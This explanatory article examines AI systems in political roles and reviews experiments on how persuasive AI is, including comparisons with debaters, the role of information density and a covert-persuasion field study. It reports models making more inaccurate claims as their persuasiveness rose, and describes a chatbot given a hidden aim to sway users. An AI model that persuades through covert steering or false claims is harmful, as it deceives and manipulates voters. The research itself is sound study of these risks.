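# Should AI Systems Hold Roles That Require Political Persuasion and Coalition-Building?

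## What counts as giving an AI a political role?

A political role is an ongoing task of influencing or making collective decisions. Canvassers, lobbyists, party negotiators and ministers all hold one. Until a few years ago, only people did this work. AI systems now write motions for members of parliament, answer voters' text messages in the voice of a candidate, and help groups of citizens find wording that most of them can accept. People disagree about how much further this should go, partly because "AI in politics" covers jobs that have very little in common.

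These systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them generate text. A raw model only continues the text it is given. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions or pursue a set aim, such as winning people over. Alignment is how closely what an AI system does, or tries to do, matches what the people responsible for it intend.

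### Six roles and three questions

Three questions help tell the jobs apart. Who is the principal, meaning the person or body the AI acts for and takes instructions from? How much discretion does the AI have? And can it bind anyone, meaning that its agreements or decisions hold without a human approving them afterwards?

| Role | Principal | Discretion | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | A politician, party or campaign | Wording and choice of arguments | No. A person signs the text or throws it away |
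| Advocate (canvasser or lobbyist) | A candidate, party or interest group | What to tell each listener in support of a fixed position | No, though listeners may hold the principal to its words |
| Personal delegate | One citizen | How the citizen's stated preferences apply to a new question | That citizen, if the rules let it vote or sign for them |
| Mediator | All the parties jointly, or whoever convened them | Which points to raise and how to word a compromise | No. The parties accept or refuse |
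| Negotiator or coalition broker | One party to the talks | Which concessions to offer, to whom and in what order | Only if the principal gave it that authority beforehand |
| Office-holder | The public, through an election or a legal appointment | The merits of the decision itself | Yes, everyone under the office |

The table lists roles in rough order of increasing authority. A personal delegate that casts a vote commits only one citizen, but a mediator may shape the text that everybody votes on, even though it can't commit anyone.

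Politicians already commonly use AI for drafting. *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) reports on a Chalmers University of Technology study which found AI-written text in nearly one in ten motions in the Swedish parliament in the latest parliamentary year, or about 300 motions. Four years earlier there had been only a handful, according to Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI* (2026). No politician disclosed using AI, so the researchers estimated the count from traces in the text. Members still sign the motions, but one who asks for "something on rural schools" and signs the result has let the AI decide some of what to propose as well as how to word it.

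An advocate speaks to people whom the principal may never meet. In the 2026 US midterm campaigns, firms sold text-messaging bots that answer voters in a candidate's style. One vendor's own count for that year was two and a half million messages and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (Prior, 2026, *AI Bots Are Impersonating Political Candidates In Midterm Text Message Campaigns*). Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, says that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the opening message and the AI takes over once the voter replies. Another vendor promises answers within 30 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to check them. The bot cannot legally commit the candidate to anything, but the candidate will have to deal with the consequences of what it wrote.

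The idea of a personal delegate comes from the physicist César Hidalgo, who wants every citizen to program an AI agent with their political preferences. The agents would negotiate with each other and write legislation without elected politicians. Strictly, a delegate does what the represented person would do, whereas a trustee uses their own judgement about that person's interests. The philosopher Ted Lechterman, in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), doubts that Hidalgo's scheme gets rid of representation. He argues that the experts who design the algorithms would hold political power, and that the likely way to authorise it would be to vote for them.

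A mediator helps others agree without taking a side. Lechterman's example is the Habermas Machine, an AI system that has helped trial groups reach consensus on divisive topics. In Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University adds the online platform pol.is and the UN's digital dialogues for peace, which both use AI as a moderator. She warns that an AI summary could misrepresent someone's view or omit an action point. She sorts AI roles into three classes, according to whether AI supports human deliberation, joins it or replaces it. These classes are useful for showing how far people remain involved, but they don't distinguish roles by whom the AI works for, so a neutral moderator and one party's speechwriter fall into the same class.

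Negotiators and coalition brokers work for a side and can make concessions on its behalf. A broker assembles a majority by trading support across issues, so it must decide which of its principal's wishes matter least. A broker that performs badly can therefore concede the wrong thing, not just fail to convince people as an advocate might.

People were trying to put AI in office before the current models existed. A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2017, and another, Sam, ran for office in New Zealand. Albania has since given a system called Diella the title of minister. Lechterman points out that voters expect officials to do more than answer prompts. Officials also supervise staff, negotiate with colleagues and take responsibility for their decisions.

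Some influential uses of AI involve no political role. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Dustin Lloyd's run in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots gave little information about him and missed his focus on small businesses, but their answers improved after he published a question-and-answer page on his campaign site. Those answers may well affect votes, but nobody had appointed the chatbots to speak for Lloyd or his opponents. A case in South Korea in October 2026 came much closer to a political role. President Lee Jae Myung cited Google's Gemini to defend the presence of two investigative agencies' chiefs at Cabinet meetings, and opposition politicians replied with Gemini answers of their own. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Lee said he used it to check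 legal facts, not to decide how to govern. If that is accurate, Gemini was an adviser, which is closest to a drafter, because the president could accept or reject its output. That classification would change if he began to adopt its answers routinely.

### Arguing and bargaining

Most of these roles involve changing minds, striking deals, or both. The social theorist Jon Elster (2005) gives the standard account of the difference in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French version of a 1995 essay. People who want to reach an agreement can argue, by trying to persuade each other through rational argument, or bargain, by exchanging threats and promises. People who argue claim that their statements are valid, while people who bargain claim to be credible, meaning that they will carry out their threats or keep their promises. A listener can weigh an argument without knowing how powerful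 the speaker is, but a promise of four votes is credible only if the speaker controls them.

Ordinary legislatures mix argument and bargaining. A government defends its bill on the merits but also threatens to resign if the bill fails, while members criticise the bill and trade favours. Even wage talks, which look like pure bargaining, include disputes about the firm's finances or expected inflation, and Elster notes that nobody can bargain about such facts any more than about tomorrow's weather.

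Neither bargaining nor arguing would be enough by itself. Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, uses the example of a cake: one person's desire for a bigger piece gives the others no reason to give up theirs, so people whose interests collide have to bargain. Bargaining also shows how strongly each side wants something, but its outcome depends on the resources each side can use against the other. Arguing lets people decide together without coercion, so many theorists tie it to legitimacy, which gives a decision or an office-holder the right to rule, as distinct from ruling well. Eriksen warns against taking this too far, since bargaining can protect proper group interests, and a good debate is not democratic if most citizens have no part in it.

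In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because people have good reasons to disguise one as the other. Large parties favour electoral rules that help large parties, and defend them in the name of stable government. Negotiators present threats as warnings. For Elster, a threat concerns something the speaker controls, while a warning concerns something the speaker does not. In the Polish Round Table Talks of 1989, the government's negotiators took care not to threaten Soviet intervention, and instead warned that it was likely if reform went too far. But speakers who have used a principle once must stand by it later, even when it hurts them, as Elster (2015) observes in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*. An AI advocate in thousands of private conversations would avoid much of this pressure to be consistent, because no listener hears what it tells the others.

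Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through argument or other communication, whether or not it gives them good reasons. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's ability to judge reasons, though philosophers disagree about exactly what that requires.

A coalition is a set of people or groups who agree to vote together, on one proposal or for a whole term. One way to build a coalition is vote trading, or logrolling. As Elster explains in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, a member votes against her real preference on an issue she cares little about, and in return another member does the same for her on an issue she cares about a great deal.

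The main risk in such trades is that one side won't deliver. In August 1789, three leaders of the French Assembly offered their colleague Jean-Joseph Mounier the two things he most wanted in the new constitution, an absolute veto for the king and a second chamber. In return they asked for concessions that included an end to the king's right to dissolve the assembly. Mounier refused. He said he would not compromise on principle, but Elster suggests that he may also have doubted whether the three could deliver the votes. He later lost on both points. In the West German assembly of 1948–49, the Social Democrats accepted a bargain, voting for an upper house in exchange for concessions that came to almost nothing. Elster argues that trades hold up better among people who expect to need each other again. This applies less well to an AI broker, because the reputation at stake is its principal's,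 and a principal who regrets a deal can blame the software.

### A council of nine

An invented example makes the roles easier to compare. Group A holds four of the nine seats on a town council, group B holds three and group C holds two. A proposal needs five votes, so any two groups can pass one together but no group can pass one alone. The council is considering two proposals, a housing scheme and a bus scheme. The points below show how much each group would gain or lose from each scheme, with zero for leaving things as they are.

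| Group | Seats | Housing scheme | Bus scheme | Both schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| B | 3 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| C | 2 | −1 | +4 | +3 |

If every group votes according to its true preference on each scheme, housing fails by four votes to five and the buses fail by two to seven. Group A could change the housing result by arguing, since it needs to convince only one councillor from B or C that the scheme is a good idea. A and C could also bargain. If A backs the buses in return for C backing the housing, both schemes pass by six votes to three. A gains four points and C gains three, while B, which had no part in the deal, loses five.

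The deal is fragile. If the housing vote comes first, A can collect C's support and then vote against the buses, which leaves A with five points and C with minus one. B can also break the deal by offering C its three votes for the buses if C drops the housing. B and C both prefer this to the original trade, and their five votes are enough to pass it. But A and B both prefer no scheme at all to the buses alone, which brings the council back to where it began. Elster recounts a real cycle of this kind, which the political scientist William Riker identified in the 1787 debates over how to choose the US president.

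An AI could take any of the six roles in this council. As a drafter, it writes the housing motion for a councillor in group A, who edits it and tables it under her own name. As an advocate for A, it messages residents about the housing shortage or makes the case for the scheme to an undecided councillor in B. As a personal delegate, it acts for one resident, who takes the bus to work, and answers the council's consultation as she would. As a mediator, it works for all three groups, collects their objections and proposes something like a smaller housing scheme beside an existing bus route, which the councillors are free to reject. As a coalition broker for A, it finds the trade with C, offers it, and tries to close the deal before B makes its counter-offer. Whether C can rely on the offer depends on whether A's four councillors authorised it or must still approve it before it binds. As an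 office-holder, it sits in one of the nine seats and votes. If it held one of C's two seats, its vote and A's four would be enough to approve the houses.

### Can it, may it, and how?

Experiments can go a long way towards showing whether AI can do this work, but its authority to do it depends on law and on what makes a decision legitimate. Even if a broker always finds the trade between A and C, that does not show that anyone is entitled to let it commit four elected councillors.

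People often confuse whether an AI could do a political job well with whether it should hold one. Lechterman objects that chatbot politicians would invent facts and be open to cyberattack, and better engineering might fix both faults. He also objects that officials must take responsibility for their choices, and it is far from obvious that greater accuracy would answer that objection. Opinion polls do not settle these questions. In a 2021 survey by Lechterman's university, a majority of Europeans said they would like AI to replace at least some of their politicians. This is evidence of how they feel about their politicians, and perhaps of what they would accept, but it is little evidence of what the systems could do.

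Answering the other two questions doesn't settle how an AI should behave in a role. Suppose group A's advocate is good at its job and breaks no law. A resident asks it whether the new housing will make her street noisier. The advocate has a report concluding that it will, but its principal wants her support.

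## How persuasive are current AI systems in controlled experiments?

Researchers have tested AI as an advocate far more often than in the other five roles. In a typical experiment, an AI argues for a fixed position with one stranger, in writing, for about ten minutes. This is close to what campaign text bots do but very different from mediating or assembling a majority. Within this narrow setting, fairly clear evidence shows that recent models change people's stated opinions more than campaign advertisements do, and more than champion debaters who prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. It is less clear why the models do so well, or how much opinion changes measured in surveys affect votes.

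### How the experiments work

Participants read a statement about a policy and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a treatment group or a control group. Those in the treatment group exchange messages with an AI instructed to persuade them toward one side. Those in the control group either have no conversation or chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's.

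Suppose researchers ran this experiment in the town with the nine-seat council, and residents in both groups started with an average rating of 40 for the housing scheme. After the treatment group talked to the AI, its average was 53, while the control group's was 41. The effect is 12 points rather than 13 because the control group's rating rose by one point without any persuasion. Because residents were assigned to the groups at random, nothing else should differ systematically between them.

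Most researchers refine this subtraction with a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) models each person's final rating as depending on their initial rating, the issue, the type of persuader and the number of conversations they had already had. Two further terms account for some persuaders being better than others and some people being easier to persuade. The estimate for the type of persuader measures the persuasive effect. It is the difference in final ratings between, say, people who talked to an elite debater and people who had the control conversation, when both started with the same opinion on the same issue.

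Some studies sort answers into "supports" and "does not support" instead of averaging ratings, so an effect of 20 points means 20 more supporters per hundred people than in the control group. On the 0 to 100 scale, a 20-point effect might come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, and someone who moves from 10 to 30 still opposes the policy. Results in the two units can't be compared directly, although news reports often compare them.

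### From parity to a lead

In early comparisons, AI and humans were about equally persuasive. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of its hundred debates against 20 experienced human debaters. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found only a few earlier studies that compared AI with humans, and these mostly suggested parity. In the paper's own experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than ordinary people with a cash incentive at steering quiz takers towards both right and wrong answers. These results are now mainly of historical interest because later models have done better against stronger opponents.

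*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The first, in August 2025, compared chatbots with video advertisements, which campaigns already pay for. Some people watched a video of up to a minute in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot. Compared with a placebo group, the video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

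The second issue was the federal minimum wage, but a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page instead of the video. Chen and colleagues instead used the result for an advertisement they had tested in an earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants. The advertisement's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration comparison is more reliable because both numbers came from the same experiment. Neither comparison holds time constant. The median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer. That might not matter to a campaign if voters are willing to have the whole conversation.

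The second experiment, in November 2025, was harder for the models because each had to argue against what the participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. For every hundred people who talked to Claude, about 19 more gave up their original side than in the placebo group. The models ranked in much the same order in both experiments and on both issues, but the gaps between adjacent models are small. On the minimum wage, Claude led GPT-5 by 2.2 points, with a standard error of 1.4 on each estimate, so its 6-point lead over Grok is much more certain. All four models did better when they argued for the liberal side. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the models or the participants, because conservatives heard the liberal case and liberals heard the conservative one.

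The models almost never refused to argue their assigned side. In the first experiment they argued it in every conversation. In the second, the only exception was a conversation in which Claude declined to persuade the participant and discussed both sides instead. These results suggest that models would rarely refuse to do everyday advocacy for a campaign. But the tasks were ordinary policy arguments, so they provide little evidence about how the models would respond if asked to smear a candidate.

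Unlike an advertisement, a skilled person can answer objections, so an AI that is more persuasive than advertisements may not be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the best human persuaders they could find. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about one of ten British policy proposals. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who chose their issues, did research beforehand and held about five practice conversations each. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent anyone from using text from a chatbot.

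| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary users of the recruitment platform | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations, and the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with research and practice | 4.6 |
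| Coached elite debaters | The same training, plus practice against the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

The debaters were persuasive, but less so than the AI. The AI moved people by about 14 points compared with the control group, which implies that the debaters moved them by about nine. The AI's average was also higher than the estimate for every individual human persuader. Within each group, the humans differed little from one another, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If persuasive talent varied as much as people tend to assume, a few of the debaters or tournament winners should have stood out.

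Coaching helped the debaters somewhat. They could rehearse against the AI, review their past results and see what it would have written at key moments in their own conversations. Uncoached debaters trailed the AI in their own round by 6.0 points, and coaching closed about two points of that gap. The 4.6-point lead in the table isn't directly comparable because it combines several rounds of the research. Coaching barely changed the debaters' messages, which were still a little under 60 words long and nearly two minutes apart.

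### Speed and the number of claims

The AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write at a debater's pace. Software delayed its replies by about a minute and a half. Message length was harder to control, because models that receive an instruction to write about 51 words often miss the mark. The researchers therefore reset the target every day, using the formula

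$$\ell = \frac{E - pM}{1 - p}$$

where $E$ is the debaters' average length, $M$ is the model's average so far and $p$ is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 55 over the first half of the conversations, the next target is 47.

The slower, briefer AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the full-speed version, and the coached debaters matched it. Both versions had the same knowledge and instructions, so the AI's lead over the best humans seems to have depended on how much it could write in the time available. The constrained AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants rated its arguments nearly 12 points weaker and said they had learned less, by a similar margin. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

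Researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. The idea that information density explains AI persuasion comes from an earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training, instructions and the information it had about the participant, to see which most affected persuasion.

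| What the researchers changed | Added effect, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | +1.6 | 10.6 for current leading models |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different post-training by OpenAI | +3.5 | 8.6 for the earlier version |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (leading commercial models) | +0.6 | 9.8 |
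| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | +0.4 | 8.5 |

The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a listener. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive advocate may therefore not need access to the largest models or permission from the companies that run them. Training a model only to imitate 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations produced no measurable gain.

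Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to each person, using people's stated reasons for their views as well as their age, gender, ideology and party. None added as much as one point. Much of the worry about political technology has been about messages that fit each voter's psychology, especially since the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to target voters. An effect of half a point could still matter across millions of voters, but a campaign would gain far more by instructing its model to use facts.

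Across the eight sets of instructions in the *Science* experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking questions and listening, were all less persuasive than the instruction to supply information. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

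The debater experiments fit the same pattern. The average number of claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was, among both humans and AI systems. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a separate advantage for being an AI. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts. The AI was still 6 points more persuasive than the humans in those conversations, so reciting too many facts does not explain why the humans lost.

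More claims might persuade more people because each adds a little weight, or because a longer list is more likely to include the argument a particular listener cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering what is on it. The data can't separate these explanations, which matters because an advocate that finds the argument a voter cares about has given her a reason, while one that overwhelms her with volume may not have.

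Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that telling a model to rely on information does not always make it more persuasive. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok but badly hurt OpenAI's models. GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 points when simply told to persuade and by 11.0 when told to rely on information. The researchers then had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions tended to change more when the persuading model urged participants to do something, such as call a state representative, and less when it openly argued with them. The prominence of sources and numbers made no visible difference.

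These ratings show only correlations, since a model may suggest calling a representative because the participant already seems convinced. They also measure how prominent sources and statistics were, not how many claims the model made. For both reasons, the two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. In the pace experiment, researchers changed the volume themselves, which gives good reason to think that sheer volume explains much of AI's lead over people. A campaign would still have to test, for each model it used, whether telling the model to be informative makes it argue better.

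### More persuasive, less accurate

If an advocate persuades by making many claims, it matters whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims from the *Science* experiments. It rated about 81% of them as more accurate than not, and professional fact-checkers largely agreed with a sample of its ratings.

However, accuracy fell in most of the conditions that raised persuasiveness. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% under the same instructions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims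 than GPT-3.5, a smaller model released more than two years earlier.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most effective model, training, instructions and personal information would move the average person by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.1. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

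The models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its inaccurate claims increased slightly but its persuasiveness did not. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports Rand's explanation that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them.

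On this account, a principal could have an advocate that is both honest and persuasive, as long as somebody pays to have its claims checked. But listeners' reactions give the principal little reason to pay. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims also left people feeling as well informed as accurate ones did. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on which model a campaign picks and how it sets the model up. This is probably the most useful finding in the literature for a politician who will have to answer for what her bot told voters.

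### Candidates instead of policies

Most people know more about a presidential candidate than about a tuition rule, and feel more loyalty to the candidate. In a December 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues therefore tested whether AI could change people's preferences between candidates. In the American part, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The model had instructions to stay respectful and factual, and to adapt its case to each participant's stated preferences. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

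The model that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Published accounts differ on how far the model that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters. Waldron, writing for Cornell University, gives 1.51 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Either shift is modest. Both accounts describe the effects as about four times those of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections, though Chen and colleagues point out that such comparisons draw on different participants and settings. People who already supported the AI's candidate became only slightly more favourable.

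In Canada and Poland, in the last weeks before their 2025 national elections, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. "This was a shockingly large effect to me," Rand said. Opinions on a Massachusetts vote to legalise psychedelic drugs also shifted by double digits. The study did not establish why the effect was so much smaller in the American presidential race, but a plausible reason is that most Americans already knew Trump well. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. If so, an AI advocate would be most effective in local races, primaries and referendums, where voters know little and opponents may have no money to reply.

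Facts mattered here as well. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Chen and colleagues observe that taking facts away from a model may make it worse at conversation in general, so these drops could overstate what the facts contributed. Discussing policies also moved people more than discussing the candidates' personalities.

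In all three countries, models that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though every model had instructions to be factual. Rand thinks the models reproduce patterns in their training data, since other studies have found more inaccuracy in right-leaning material online. If he is right, two rival parties could give the same model the same instructions to be factual, and it could still make more inaccurate claims for one party than for the other.

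### What a shift of several points is worth

In the election experiments, the point shift on the rating scale was close to the percentage of participants who changed sides, though the two measure different things. Rand told the news agency AFP that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, and about one in 25 in the United States, as The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports. He added that intentions are not votes. A campaign that won over one in 25 of all voters from its opponent would move the margin by about eight points, enough to overturn a close result but not a lopsided one, though none of these experiments attempted to do this.

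The participants had agreed to take part and were paid. In the debater experiments, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to discuss policy with a stranger. Most voters would never start such a conversation, and those who would are probably not typical. Participants also heard only one side. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the opposing party's advocate, friends, newspapers and television.

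The experiments also took place entirely in writing, which favours an AI that can produce 300 words in a second. The canvassers had to type to strangers and could not use their voices, their faces or any local reputation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better in person, or with listeners who already know and trust them, though they also cite recent experiments in which video was little more persuasive than text. Until someone runs the comparison on a doorstep or in a committee room, AI's lead over experts is established only for text, though a lot of politics happens in text, including the text-message campaigns of 2026.

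Participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Follow-up surveys help test this, because people have less reason to keep up a polite answer months later. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and in the American election experiment about a third did. The longest follow-up was in the debater experiments, where the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

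Some of the change was therefore real, and it lasted longer than any change the humans produced, but about 85% of it had gone by the follow-up. The follow-up can't show how much of the lost change was ordinary forgetting and how much was never a firm opinion. A conversation in the week before polling day might be worth several times as much to a campaign as one in the spring, unless repeated conversations sustain the effect, which these experiments did not test.

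Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who could sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05).

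Instructing the model to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Political professionals have long distinguished persuasion from mobilisation, and an AI advocate evidently needs a different approach for each. A party that chose its model based on opinion experiments might pick the wrong one for getting its supporters to vote.

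With that result in mind, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, new instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, then tested it against professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers and the AI each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus they had earned in the study.

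Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence, making the AI more than three times as effective. The AI was better both at getting people to give and at getting donors to give more. These sums are very small, and they came from money that participants had received minutes earlier. AppcoUK raised about £36 per donor in its real campaigns, and people presumably think harder about giving that much. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

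## Does AI persuasion work in real campaigns and everyday use?

In laboratory studies, researchers usually paid people to talk to a persuasive AI. Campaigns, and companies that want to influence their chatbots' users, first have to get people into such a conversation. Evidence from 2026 suggests that getting them into it is the hard part. People who hardly respond to a chatbot's passing remarks change their minds when the same kind of model argues with them at length, but few people start such an argument on their own.

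### A chatbot with a hidden aim

The most direct test is a field experiment, which studies people in conditions close to everyday life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Users could bring over their preferences from other chatbots. After four weeks, once users were familiar with the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. They preregistered their analysis, filing the plan before they had any results.

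For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or automation. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers had assigned 632 of these other users to have one conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a laboratory experiment. About four in five of them took the survey and had that conversation.

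The researchers measured opinions with three questions, each on a five-point scale. They report the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for or against $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

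The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the combined scale, and the one-point shift on the $1,500 proposal is not distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks also detected no effect.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade anyone. Universal basic income came up in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The researchers had chosen the subject because it fits into many everyday conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

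The covert chatbot's effect was small only partly because some users never heard the assigned argument. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who heard the argument because of it, its average effect on them was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51), only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. When the covert chatbot raised the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose usual topics offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.

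Timing probably also explains some of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert remark could be several weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within the previous day, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't causal, because it depends on what people chose to talk about, but it fits the laboratory evidence that much of the effect fades.

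An earlier test on the same service best supports the idea that attention matters. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The comparison with basic income is loose because the subject was different, but the service and users were the same, and in this test the users had a reason to stay on the subject.

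Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they measure how persuasive a chatbot is in a persuasive conversation but not how often such conversations begin. To have a larger effect, a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But these differences were only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and these users sent about as many messages as the other groups, so the threat of losing customers may be weaker than the survey answers suggest.

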